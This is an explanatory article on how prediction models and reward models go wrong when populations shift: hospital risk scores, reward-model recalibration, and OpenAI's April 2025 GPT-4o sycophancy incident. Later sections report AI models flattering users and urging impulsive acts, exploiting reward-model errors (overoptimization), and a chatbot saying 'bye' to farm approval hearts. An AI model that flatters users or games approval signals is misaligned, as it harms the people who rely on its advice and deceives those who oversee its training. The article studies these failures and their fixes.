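In the sepsis example there were too few alarms, whereas lower specificity means too many false ones. The same distorted records could cause both problems. They include patients who looked very ill but survived because of treatment, so a model retrained on them predicts less accurately who will die. A hospital that still wants to identify the same share of deaths then has to accept more false alarms.

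The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes another study of intensive-care data in which repeated updates could raise the false positive rate while AUC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. This conflicts with the usual advice to discard older cases after a sudden change in patients or care. Older records are valuable here if they predate the model's effect on treatment, so a hospital needs to know why performance changed before deciding which data to keep.

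### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign wards or hospitals to use the model or not, then compare patients' outcomes rather than the model's accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of safety. But Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a trial is expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may need an update and another test. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes comparing patients whose risk scores are just above and just below the alarm threshold instead. These patients should be much alike, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alarm. The model can change during the study, but the results apply mainly to patients near the threshold.

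Prediction under intervention replaces the single risk with a separate estimate for each treatment. For a patient in the sepsis example, the model would estimate a risk of 40% without early treatment and 20% with it. The difference between the estimates also shows who benefits from treatment, which a high risk alone does not. But hospitals usually treat sicker patients more, so a treatment can look harmful in ordinary records. Unless the data come from a randomised trial, the analyst has to assume that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

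*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applies the idea to preventive treatments, such as blood pressure drugs, using data from 4 million people in Britain. A simple version gave inconsistent estimates over time, while the best-calibrated version had an average calibration error of 0.1 percentage points. However, the approach relies on a known causal structure, and good calibration on observed outcomes cannot confirm the predictions for treatments people did not receive.

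A held-back group avoids much of this modelling. The hospital withholds the score for a random sample of patients, whose doctors treat them without seeing it, and fits the next model only to that sample. In the sepsis example, 40% of the held-back high-risk patients would have the event, so the updated prediction would stay at 40%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that patients who were scored but not treated are not a substitute. Doctors may have left them untreated because they looked healthier than their scores suggested.

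The size of the group involves a trade-off:

total cost = k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

Here n is the number of patients held back out of N, k₁ is the average cost to a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost to a patient whose score comes from a model fitted to n people. Holding back more patients gives the rest a better model but leaves more patients without a score.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size for a group of pregnant women who go without a score that identifies those at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder that aspirin can help to prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300, or 2.6%. Their figures imply roughly 15 to 30 more cases in that group than if the women had received the score. The estimate relies partly on synthetic data, but it gives an idea of the harm involved. It also shows why the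 method suits national programmes better than single intensive care units, which treat far fewer patients.

They also prove that the total cost with a held-back group can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size, so an eightfold larger population would have four times the cost. Without updates, or with updates that ignore the model's effect on treatment, the cost grows at least as fast as the population. They assume for the proof that drift continues and that the score becomes more useful as it becomes more accurate.

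Recording what doctors did is the least controversial remedy, and most of the others work better with it. The record should include each prediction, whether anyone saw it, and which treatment followed. When fewer events occur than predicted, the model may be working well if doctors usually act on the alarms, but it is probably overestimating risk if they ignore them. Mount Sinai's researchers recommend that health systems start tracking affected patients promptly. Chislett and colleagues doubt that most British health services have the digital systems to do so. Even a complete record cannot show whether a doctor would have given the same treatment without the score. A hospital could avoid that uncertainty by fixing the treatment for each score, but doctors would then lose their discretion.

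### The ethics of a held-back group

The main objection to a held-back group is that it denies some patients useful information for the benefit of others. A doctor is supposed to use whatever helps the patient in front of them, and people in a random sample do not consent to going without that information. Equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which option is better, usually justifies randomised trials. Chislett and colleagues argue that this justification fails once a hospital knows that a score works. A hospital has no reason to use a score that doesn't help, and withholding one that does deprives the held-back patients of its benefit.

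Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives also harm people, because an outdated or wrongly updated score is inaccurate for everyone. Chislett and colleagues add that patients whose scores are withheld can still receive every treatment, that their doctors still assess them, and that random selection does not single out a disadvantaged group. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices better, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the resulting model could be less accurate for groups who seldom volunteer. Withholding scores from whole hospitals or regions would give neighbours the same care, but care would then depend on where people live.

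How convincing these replies are depends on how much harm a missing score could do. Chislett and colleagues think a held-back group might be defensible for a Scottish score that estimates the risk of emergency admission over the next year. Family doctors receive the score monthly and consider it alongside much other information, so the harm from a missing score is likely to be small and slow. Chislett and colleagues reject a held-back group for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its predictions every 15 minutes for patients already in hospital. A missed warning could kill a patient, and these patients are too ill to give meaningful consent. A held-back group is therefore hardest to justify where predictions have the strongest effect on outcomes.

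The objection is weaker when a hospital first introduces a model. Balcarcel and colleagues note that few intensive-care models have improved patients' outcomes, so equipoise still exists for most of them. The hospital could randomly assign some wards to use the model, then use the other wards as a comparison to measure its benefit and as a source of data for the first update. If the trial showed that the alarms saved lives, withholding them would be much harder to defend, and later updates would have to rely on treatment records and causal assumptions.

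## Reward models when the users or the answers change

In hospitals, giving a model a new intercept or slope often corrected much of its error with little effort. These repairs help a reward model less, because developers mostly use it to rank answers and neither repair changes the ranking. The ranking can become wrong when the product attracts people with different preferences, or when training leads the chatbot to write answers unlike those the raters compared.

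### How a majority can flip

Suppose a chatbot can give a short or a long answer to a common question. In group A, 70% of people prefer the short answer, and in group B only 20% do. When the developer collects its training comparisons, 80% of users belong to group A, so the overall share that prefers the short answer is

0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 20% = 60%

A calibrated reward model therefore scores the short answer 0.41 higher than the long one. Then the product spreads until half its users belong to group B:

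0.50 × 70% + 0.50 × 20% = 45%

The majority now prefers the long answer, although nobody has changed their mind. The reward model still predicts 60% for the short answer, so a chatbot that follows it gives most users the answer they like less. The majority preference switches to the long answer as soon as group A makes up less than 60% of users.

The original 60% was calibrated for the whole population, but it did not show that four in five people in group B wanted the long answer. Before the users changed, giving everyone the short answer suited 60% of them, while giving each group the answer most of its members preferred would have suited 72%. After the change, those figures were 45% and 75%. A developer who checked only the pooled calibration would have missed a sizeable problem even before the change.

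### Why a new intercept or slope cannot fix it

Recalibrating a reward model means fitting two numbers to recent comparisons:

logit P(first answer preferred) = a + b · (r(first) − r(second))

Developers usually show the two answers in random order, which forces the intercept a to be zero. Let d be the short answer's lead in score. If the short answer comes first, the formula gives it log-odds of a + b · d. If it comes second, the long answer has log-odds of a − b · d, so the short one has −a + b · d. The order on the screen should not affect which answer people prefer, so the short answer's log-odds must be the same in both cases, and a must be 0. A nonzero a only describes a habit of picking whichever answer comes first.

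The slope b multiplies every difference in score. A slope of 0.5 would shrink the short answer's lead from 0.41 to 0.20 and its predicted share from 60% to 55%, but no positive slope can bring that share below 50%. A prediction of 45% would require a slope of about −0.5, which would also reverse the order of every other pair, so the model would start to score wrong answers above right ones. As long as the groups agree about most pairs, the fitted slope will stay positive and the short answer will stay ahead.

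Raj (2026) proves in *PEBS* that a positive slope cannot change the winner among several answers either. Raj also fitted a separate intercept and slope to each of 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbots' answers from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a rater's scores fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, but the share of pairs the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.3%. Most of the improvement came from learning how generous each rater was.

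Rescaling achieves just as little when the scores train a policy. Developers usually make the policy maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model before this training, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. The best policy, in the form that Sahu and Wells (2026) give in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, is

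π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) · exp(r(answer) / β)

A constant added to every score cancels out. Multiplying every score by b has the same effect as dividing β by b, so correcting the slope only changes the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that π₀ gives the short and the long answer equally often and that β is 0.1. The short answer's lead of 0.41 makes the trained policy choose it 98% of the time. Halving the slope lowers this to 88%. If the reward model had learned the new users' preferences, the policy would choose the short answer only 12% of the time. Through training, a modest change in the users can therefore almost completely reverse what the chatbot should do.

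### When the scale of the scores matters

The scale of the scores matters when a developer compares them with a fixed cut-off. For example, a developer might keep only answers with at least a 70% predicted chance of beating a standard reply. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the standard reply has a predicted chance of 73% and passes. If the model is overconfident and the correct slope is 0.8, the corrected chance is 69% and the answer should fail.

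Scale also matters when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose one answer leads another by 1 point for helpfulness but trails it by 1.5 points for safety, so the safer answer wins by half a point. If the helpfulness model's scores double, the more helpful answer wins by half a point instead, even though each model still ranks the answers the same way. Recalibrating each reward separately would prevent this.

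Raj reports one training run in which rescaling seemed to help directly. The policy's quality collapsed under the uncorrected reward once its KL divergence from the starting model reached 1, but it did not collapse under the corrected reward. A smaller slope works like a stronger KL penalty, which may partly explain the result, so the run is weak evidence that the correction gave the policy any new information about people's preferences.

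### How much real groups differ

The largest measurements come from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), in which 23,404 people in Britain and the United States each talked to two of 28 chatbots side by side and chose the better one. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

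Many of the lower-ranked chatbots had almost the same score, so a shift of two or three places can reflect a small difference in preferences. But chance is unlikely to explain why age mattered most, because the researchers used only three age groups, which should have made the ranks by age steadier than those for the smaller ethnic groups.

Nationality would be a poor way to group people for this purpose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by Meta researchers of 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose among answers that expressed different values, such as a religious or a secular response to someone's loss. Their choices varied widely within every country.

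Other demographic categories may not do much better. Raj compared six characteristics of the PRISM raters with the intercepts and slopes fitted to them and found only one clear link, between gender and the intercept, which accounted for 1.8% of the variation. The intercepts and slopes describe how people use a rating scale, so this result doesn't contradict the age differences in what they prefer. But a developer who records everyone's age and gender could easily miss the difference that matters, such as whether a user is an expert or a beginner.

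### Reweighting old comparisons

If the developer knows which group each rater belonged to, it can correct for a new mix of users without collecting any new comparisons. Survey researchers have long used the necessary weights, and *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies them to the people who label training data:

weight of a group = its share of the target population / its share of the raters

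In the example, a comparison from group A gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, and one from group B gets 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5. Out of 1,000 old comparisons, 560 people in group A and 40 in group B chose the short answer. After weighting, they count as 350 and 100, which gives the correct 45%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 200 people in group B now carry half the weight. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted people.

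Reweighting works only if preferences within each group stay the same. Early users from group B may be unusual. If 40% of the newcomers to group B prefer the short answer, and they come to dominate the group, the true overall share is about 55%. Most users still prefer the short answer, so reweighting has made a correct model wrong. By the sample-size formula used earlier for clinical models, the developer needs only about 40 newcomers for a good chance of telling 40% from 20%. If preferences within a group have changed over time, giving older comparisons less weight may help more.

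*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested reweighting on PRISM. Each rater's weight was their chance of being picked for a panel of 145 people by sortition, the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. The panel matched American adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. The researchers compared the trained models against 75 principles that a representative American panel had produced. Models trained on the weighted data did better than those trained on unweighted data, and the difference grew with model size.

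Models trained only on comparisons from one such panel did even better, despite having much less data. This is surprising because the weighted training objective equals the average of the objectives for all the panels the lottery could draw. The researchers used a single panel in their main experiments, so its advantage may be partly due to luck. They also let raters from other countries fill the American quotas, which assumes that people of the same age, education and religion want similar things wherever they live.

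Reweighting cannot reveal a preference for an answer that nobody saw. Zhang and colleagues asked 21 language models for everyday advice and found that their answers in English mostly favored secular values and individual self-expression. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model included none that emphasized tradition, or none that emphasized security. If group B wants answers like these but was never shown any, giving its old choices more weight only shows which of the other answers it disliked least.

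The researchers tested this by training models to favour each kind of value. Models trained on the answers already in PRISM barely beat the originals. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, the models fine-tuned on those answers won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. A language model both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the data but provides little evidence about whether people would be happier. It still suggests that a developer with new kinds of users should vary the answers it shows them before collecting more labels.

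### Separate predictions for each group

A model that predicts 70% for group A and 20% for group B remains correct when the mix changes. The developer can then give each group its own answer or combine the predictions using current shares. Petrova and colleagues built a model of this kind, in which a chatbot's score for a given person is

overall score + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + political adjustment) / √3

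To estimate a whole country's score, they average the adjustments, weighted by census shares. Averaging scores differs slightly from averaging probabilities, and in the two-group example it would give 43% when the true share is 45%. Near an even split, this difference could lead to the wrong winner. They also assume that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add together without interacting.

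Small groups need more caution, since a separate estimate for each may be mostly noise. A common remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average:

estimate = ω · group's own result + (1 − ω) · overall result, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance between groups and V is the sampling variance of the group's own result. Suppose 5 of 25 people in a new group (20%) choose the short answer, compared with 60% of all users, and groups typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points. Then ω is 0.86 and the estimate for the group is about 26%. Raj used this method for individual raters, and it predicted their scores slightly better than fitting each rater alone.

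Serving each group its own answer requires knowing who the user is. People may not want to tell a chatbot their age or politics, and a guess based on how they write will sometimes be wrong. Even a correct guess would give the short answer to the 30% of group A who prefer the long one. Asking users whether they want short answers would often be simpler.

### Collecting new comparisons

Refitting on comparisons from current users doesn't require the developer to assume that groups are stable or to know anyone's group. It is also more practical than in medicine, where a hospital may have to wait years for enough deaths to refit its model. By the same sample-size formula, about 85 new comparisons of the short and long answers would probably be enough to show that the old prediction of 60% is wrong. Showing that the majority now prefers the long answer takes nearly 800, because the share who prefer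 the short one, 45%, is close to half. A developer can't collect that many for every pair of answers, so it has to rely on the model to generalize from some pairs to others.

The developer can make a smaller repair if they know what the new users want. In the example, subtracting 0.61 from the score of every short answer gives the correct prediction of 45%. Like a new intercept, this correction is a single number, but it can change the ranking because it applies only to short answers. It would make the scores less accurate on questions where both groups like short answers, so the developer should test it on several kinds of question first.

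### Training for the worst case

A developer that cannot tell who its future users will be could choose the policy that does best under the least favourable mix. If the chatbot gives the short answer with probability q, the chance that a user gets the answer they prefer is

- group A: 30% + 40% · q
- group B: 80% − 60% · q

The lower of the two percentages is highest at q = 0.5, where both are 50%, so the safest policy is to toss a coin. A coin toss also gives the best guarantee for mixes between 80/20 and 50/50, because at 60/40 every policy suits exactly half of the users.

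The four approaches compare as follows in the example:

| Approach | Users who get the answer they prefer at 80/20 | At 50/50 | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 60% | 45% | Nothing |
| Reweight or refit one model for everyone | 60% | 55% | Raters' groups and current shares, or new comparisons |
| Predict for each group separately | 72% | 75% | Each user's group |
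| Train for the worst mix | 50% | 50% | A range of possible mixes |

Worst-case training looks poor here because the groups want opposite things. It should cost less where some third answer is acceptable to both.

Sahu and Wells developed several versions of it that don't require group labels. One gives more weight to training examples on which the model makes large errors, since these may come from people the model serves badly. But comparisons mislabelled by careless raters also produce large errors, so this version can give them more weight too.

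In their first experiment, they trained small language models on a mixture of two artificial rewards and then changed the mixture. As the mixture moved away from the original, the reward fell steadily under ordinary training but stayed high with the best robust version. They also trained models on one dataset and tested them on Anthropic's human comparisons. The robust method raised the relative probability of people's preferred answer in 77.3% of pairs for a smaller model and 78.0% for a larger one, compared with 73.8% and 75.0% without the robust part. These gains are modest, and neither experiment involved a real change in users.

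### When training changes the answers

A reward model can also become inaccurate even if its users stay the same. It learns from answers the policy wrote before training, and training then moves the policy towards answers with high scores. Some of those scores are high by mistake, so the policy tends to drift towards the reward model's errors. The average score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, a problem known as overoptimization.

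In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) treat the change in answers as covariate shift. People's preferences between any two answers stay the same, but a new policy produces different answers. A reward model too simple to be right about every answer will fit best on the kinds it saw most often in training, which are not the kinds the new policy tends to produce. Even unlimited comparisons of the old answers would not solve this.

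Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, weighted by how likely the new policy is to produce them:

weight = π_new(chosen) · π_new(rejected) / (π_old(chosen) · π_old(rejected))

If the new policy is three times as likely to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Like the group weights, it is the new frequency divided by the old one. The developer can calculate it without new labels, but needs the old policy's probability for every answer.

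The procedure alternates between the two models:

1. Train the reward model on the original comparisons.
2. Train the policy on its scores for 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate the weights for the new policy and retrain the reward model.
4. Continue training the policy, now measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one.

Ackermann and colleagues report the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer, after standard training and after three rounds of their method:

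| Task and model | Standard training | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The correction helped in every case, though the gains for chatbots were small. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B also reflects a weak baseline, since a simpler training method without a separate reward model reached 64.8%. Only the results in the first row are averaged over several runs.

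It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its parts, so the raw weights vary enormously and a few comparisons would dominate the training. To prevent this, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001. A comparison that has become 10⁵⁰ times less probable then keeps 89% of its weight, so the reward model is retrained on almost the same data as before.

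A separate test with Pythia 1B supports the same conclusion. Standard training scored 59.6%, moving the starting point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5% without changing the reward model, and the full method reached 71.7%. Changing the penalty therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining gain of about four points was measured in single runs, and results for this model varied by two or three points between runs.

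These experiments used another reward model instead of people to label the comparisons and judge the results. The method also worked with a small commercial language model in that role, raising the score from 57.0% to 70.4%, but neither test shows what human users would think.

Weighting also cannot help if the policy starts to write answers unlike any in the old data. The hospital that refused ECMO to certain patients had the same problem, since no adjustment to its records could show how those patients would have fared with the treatment. Liu, Xu and colleagues' survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models often deteriorate when the topic, difficulty or format of the answers changes. If the old data contain nothing like the new answers, the developer needs people to compare the new ones.

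### Measuring the error during training

Few studies have checked whether a reward stays calibrated while the policy changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) did so in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, and the reward was a larger model's estimate of the probability that each final answer was correct. The larger model never saw the answer key, but the researchers could use it to check the estimates at every step.

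They had recalibrated the estimates beforehand, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models:

logit(reward) = 1.04 · logit(estimate) − 0.56

The intercept is useful here, unlike in a comparison of two answers, because the larger model scores one answer at a time against a fixed standard, as a clinical model assesses one patient at a time. The larger model's estimates were too high on average, and the correction lowers an estimate of 60% to 47%.

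Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers. For a more conventional judge built on the same model, the gap was 0.09 to 0.13. The expected calibration error was 0.074 for the new reward and 0.141 for the conventional one. There was no sign that the small model had learned to exploit errors in the reward, which would have raised the average reward relative to the true share of correct answers.

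Training with the better-calibrated judge raised the small model's accuracy on a standard test from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% using the answer key and 75.5% using the conventional judge. The difference between the two judges was within the noise, so better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. One reason may be that in 57% of the groups of eight answers to the same problem, the answers were all right or all wrong. The training method relies on differences within a group, so the model could learn almost nothing from those groups.

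The calibration did not carry over to harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the small model mostly failed, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The reward still ranked answers well, with an AUC of 0.89, so this resembles the clinical cases where recalibration worked. They suggest refitting the two numbers on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. They had not yet tried this, but on programming tasks a similar refit lowered the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

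These results come from one training run of one small model, and 100 steps is a short time for a policy to find weaknesses in its reward. More importantly, every problem had a correct answer that a program could check. A developer that trains on people's preferences has no such check and would have to ask people to compare the policy's latest answers. Detecting an average gap of 5 points takes nearly 800 comparisons, and these must come from people who resemble the current users. Checking whether the reward is right for group B as well takes about 800 comparisons from that group alone.

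## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: when user approval became a training signal

The easiest way to find out what current users prefer is to use the ratings they already give. ChatGPT lets people mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards for training GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. Users' approval was a poor guide to whether an answer was good for them, so the update failed even though the ratings were recent and came from real users.

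### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains each update on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results from training without the new user-feedback reward, so the size of that reward's effect is unknown.

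The update began rolling out on 24 April and reached all users the next day. ChatGPT was soon validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The programmer Simon Willison described the new prompt as a temporary fix, and OpenAI later acknowledged that prompts change a model's behaviour less than training does.

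The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Comparing the April version only with its predecessor would therefore have understated the problem, just as a drift detector can miss an error that was there from the start.

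### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI had four kinds of check, and only one gave any warning:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Malicious users, high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Ratings, choices between two answers, usage | Users liked it |
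| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Slightly "off" |

None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although under its published principles the model was supposed to avoid it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of the launch process.

Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI said that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, OpenAI knew that some testers were uneasy and launched anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

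An A/B test gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. It can reveal that a reward model misjudges what people like, because users will rate the new version worse. But if people like answers that harm them, those answers will score well in both training and the test, so the problem will go undetected. OpenAI's test could confirm that users approved of the new version, but since user approval was also a training signal, it was not independent evidence that the answers were better.

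The test selected for approval a second time. OpenAI had built many versions of the update and tried a handful of them on users. It chose the one that people preferred and were more likely to come back to daily. Suppose the ratings of five versions depend equally on usefulness and flattery, which vary independently. On average, the top-rated version will be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in both. Choosing by ratings would therefore have favoured flattery even if OpenAI had never used ratings in training.

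Many people complained about the update even though test users had liked it. Those who complained may have been an unusually vocal minority. Flattery may also be pleasant in a single answer but irritating after a week. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The complaints were useful because people could describe what was wrong, which they can't do with a thumbs-down.

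### More people asking for personal advice

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. It did not name this shift as a cause of the failure, which it attributed to the training changes and gaps in its tests. It is plausible that OpenAI's measures had not kept up with its users, but this is an inference.

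A thumbs-up on a coding answer often means that the code worked, while a thumbs-up on advice about a quarrel may mean only that ChatGPT took the user's side. Suppose that users rate the better of two answers higher in 80% of practical conversations and 40% of personal ones. If 10% of conversations are personal, the better answer gets the higher rating 76% of the time. If that share rises to 30%, the figure falls to 68%, even though nobody rates differently. A developer who looked only at the average would still see a useful signal, even though the ratings would be worse than chance in personal conversations.

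Further evidence suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had not kept up with how people used ChatGPT. The company said personal advice had not been a primary focus, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of psychological distress. But OpenAI published no figures on how much personal use had grown, and a gradual change over a year cannot explain why ChatGPT's behaviour changed in two days. The growth in personal use more likely explains why the flattery could do so much harm and why OpenAI did not test for it.

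Data from another chatbot show a similar change. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for those that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. The six topics where such conversations were most common each grew as a share of rated conversations, and such conversations also became more common within each topic. The researchers could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more open, or whether different people had begun to leave ratings. A developer who trains on ratings therefore has to monitor who gives them as well as who uses the product.

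### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and similar behaviour as a reason to block a launch even if the A/B results looked good, to add a test phase with volunteers, and to give more weight to expert testers' judgement. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test messages of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

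The offline result shares some of the weakness of the April A/B test, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on this kind of score. The measurement on real traffic is better evidence because it used a random sample of answers, so it did not depend on who chose to leave a rating. An outside comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists also favoured GPT-5 over GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

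Later evaluations more closely matched how people use the product. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a new evaluation of emotional reliance and work with more than 170 mental health experts in 2025, which made responses that fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less frequent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that, for a model update in August 2026, the company ran its safety evaluations, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those settings.

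Preliminary experiments in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggest that a model trained or steered to avoid sycophancy may also fail to change its answer when a user gives it a good reason to.

User approval continued to influence OpenAI's decisions after the company changed the rewards. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with people. A memo linked to this message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but kept it available until February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

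### How much sycophancy comes from preferences

Sycophancy probably doesn't come only from training on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it after each training stage in three small open models, using three tests. Before any preference training, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. They had picked it up from ordinary text and examples of good answers. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

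This doesn't rule out OpenAI's explanation. The open models learned from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, whereas OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' ratings. Yang and colleagues also note that larger models had written many of the example answers, and preference training may have made those models sycophantic. Their result fits the report that the version before the April update was already too flattering.

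Preferences also differ between groups of raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took three public datasets and compared how often the preferred answer was the more validating one with how often it was the less validating one. The difference was only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points overall, and much of it came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the results diverged:

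| Dataset | Who chose the answers | Lead of the more validating answer on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | −2.3 points |

The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap. But of the three groups, the visitors choosing the answer they personally liked are the most similar to ChatGPT users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they favoured unwarranted validation the most.

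Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of memory, which OpenAI suspected of making sycophancy worse in some cases. They gave 14 models a short profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. A developer who tests a chatbot without stored user information may therefore underestimate how often it will flatter real users.

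Replacing users' ratings with a language-model judge does not necessarily solve the problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for "supportiveness", the rules rewarded answers that validated the user's views. The team chose values like this, which judges seemed likely to confuse with agreement, and trained a small model on 20 sets of rules for them. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9%, compared with 36.9% under rules that favoured the opposite values.

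### Approval is easier to predict than welfare

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would show approval of an answer by marking it with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The raw probabilities were probably far too high, because hearts made up 10% of the training examples but only about 0.1% of real reactions. Adjusting the model's intercept could correct most of that error, but it would not make hearts a better measure of what helps people.

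They then used the predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to every message. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. If Meta had looked only at hearts, it would have chosen the last version. The harm showed up in the helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on expert annotators' choices. Even the 28% increase meant only about 280 more hearts per million answers, and 99.9% of answers received none.

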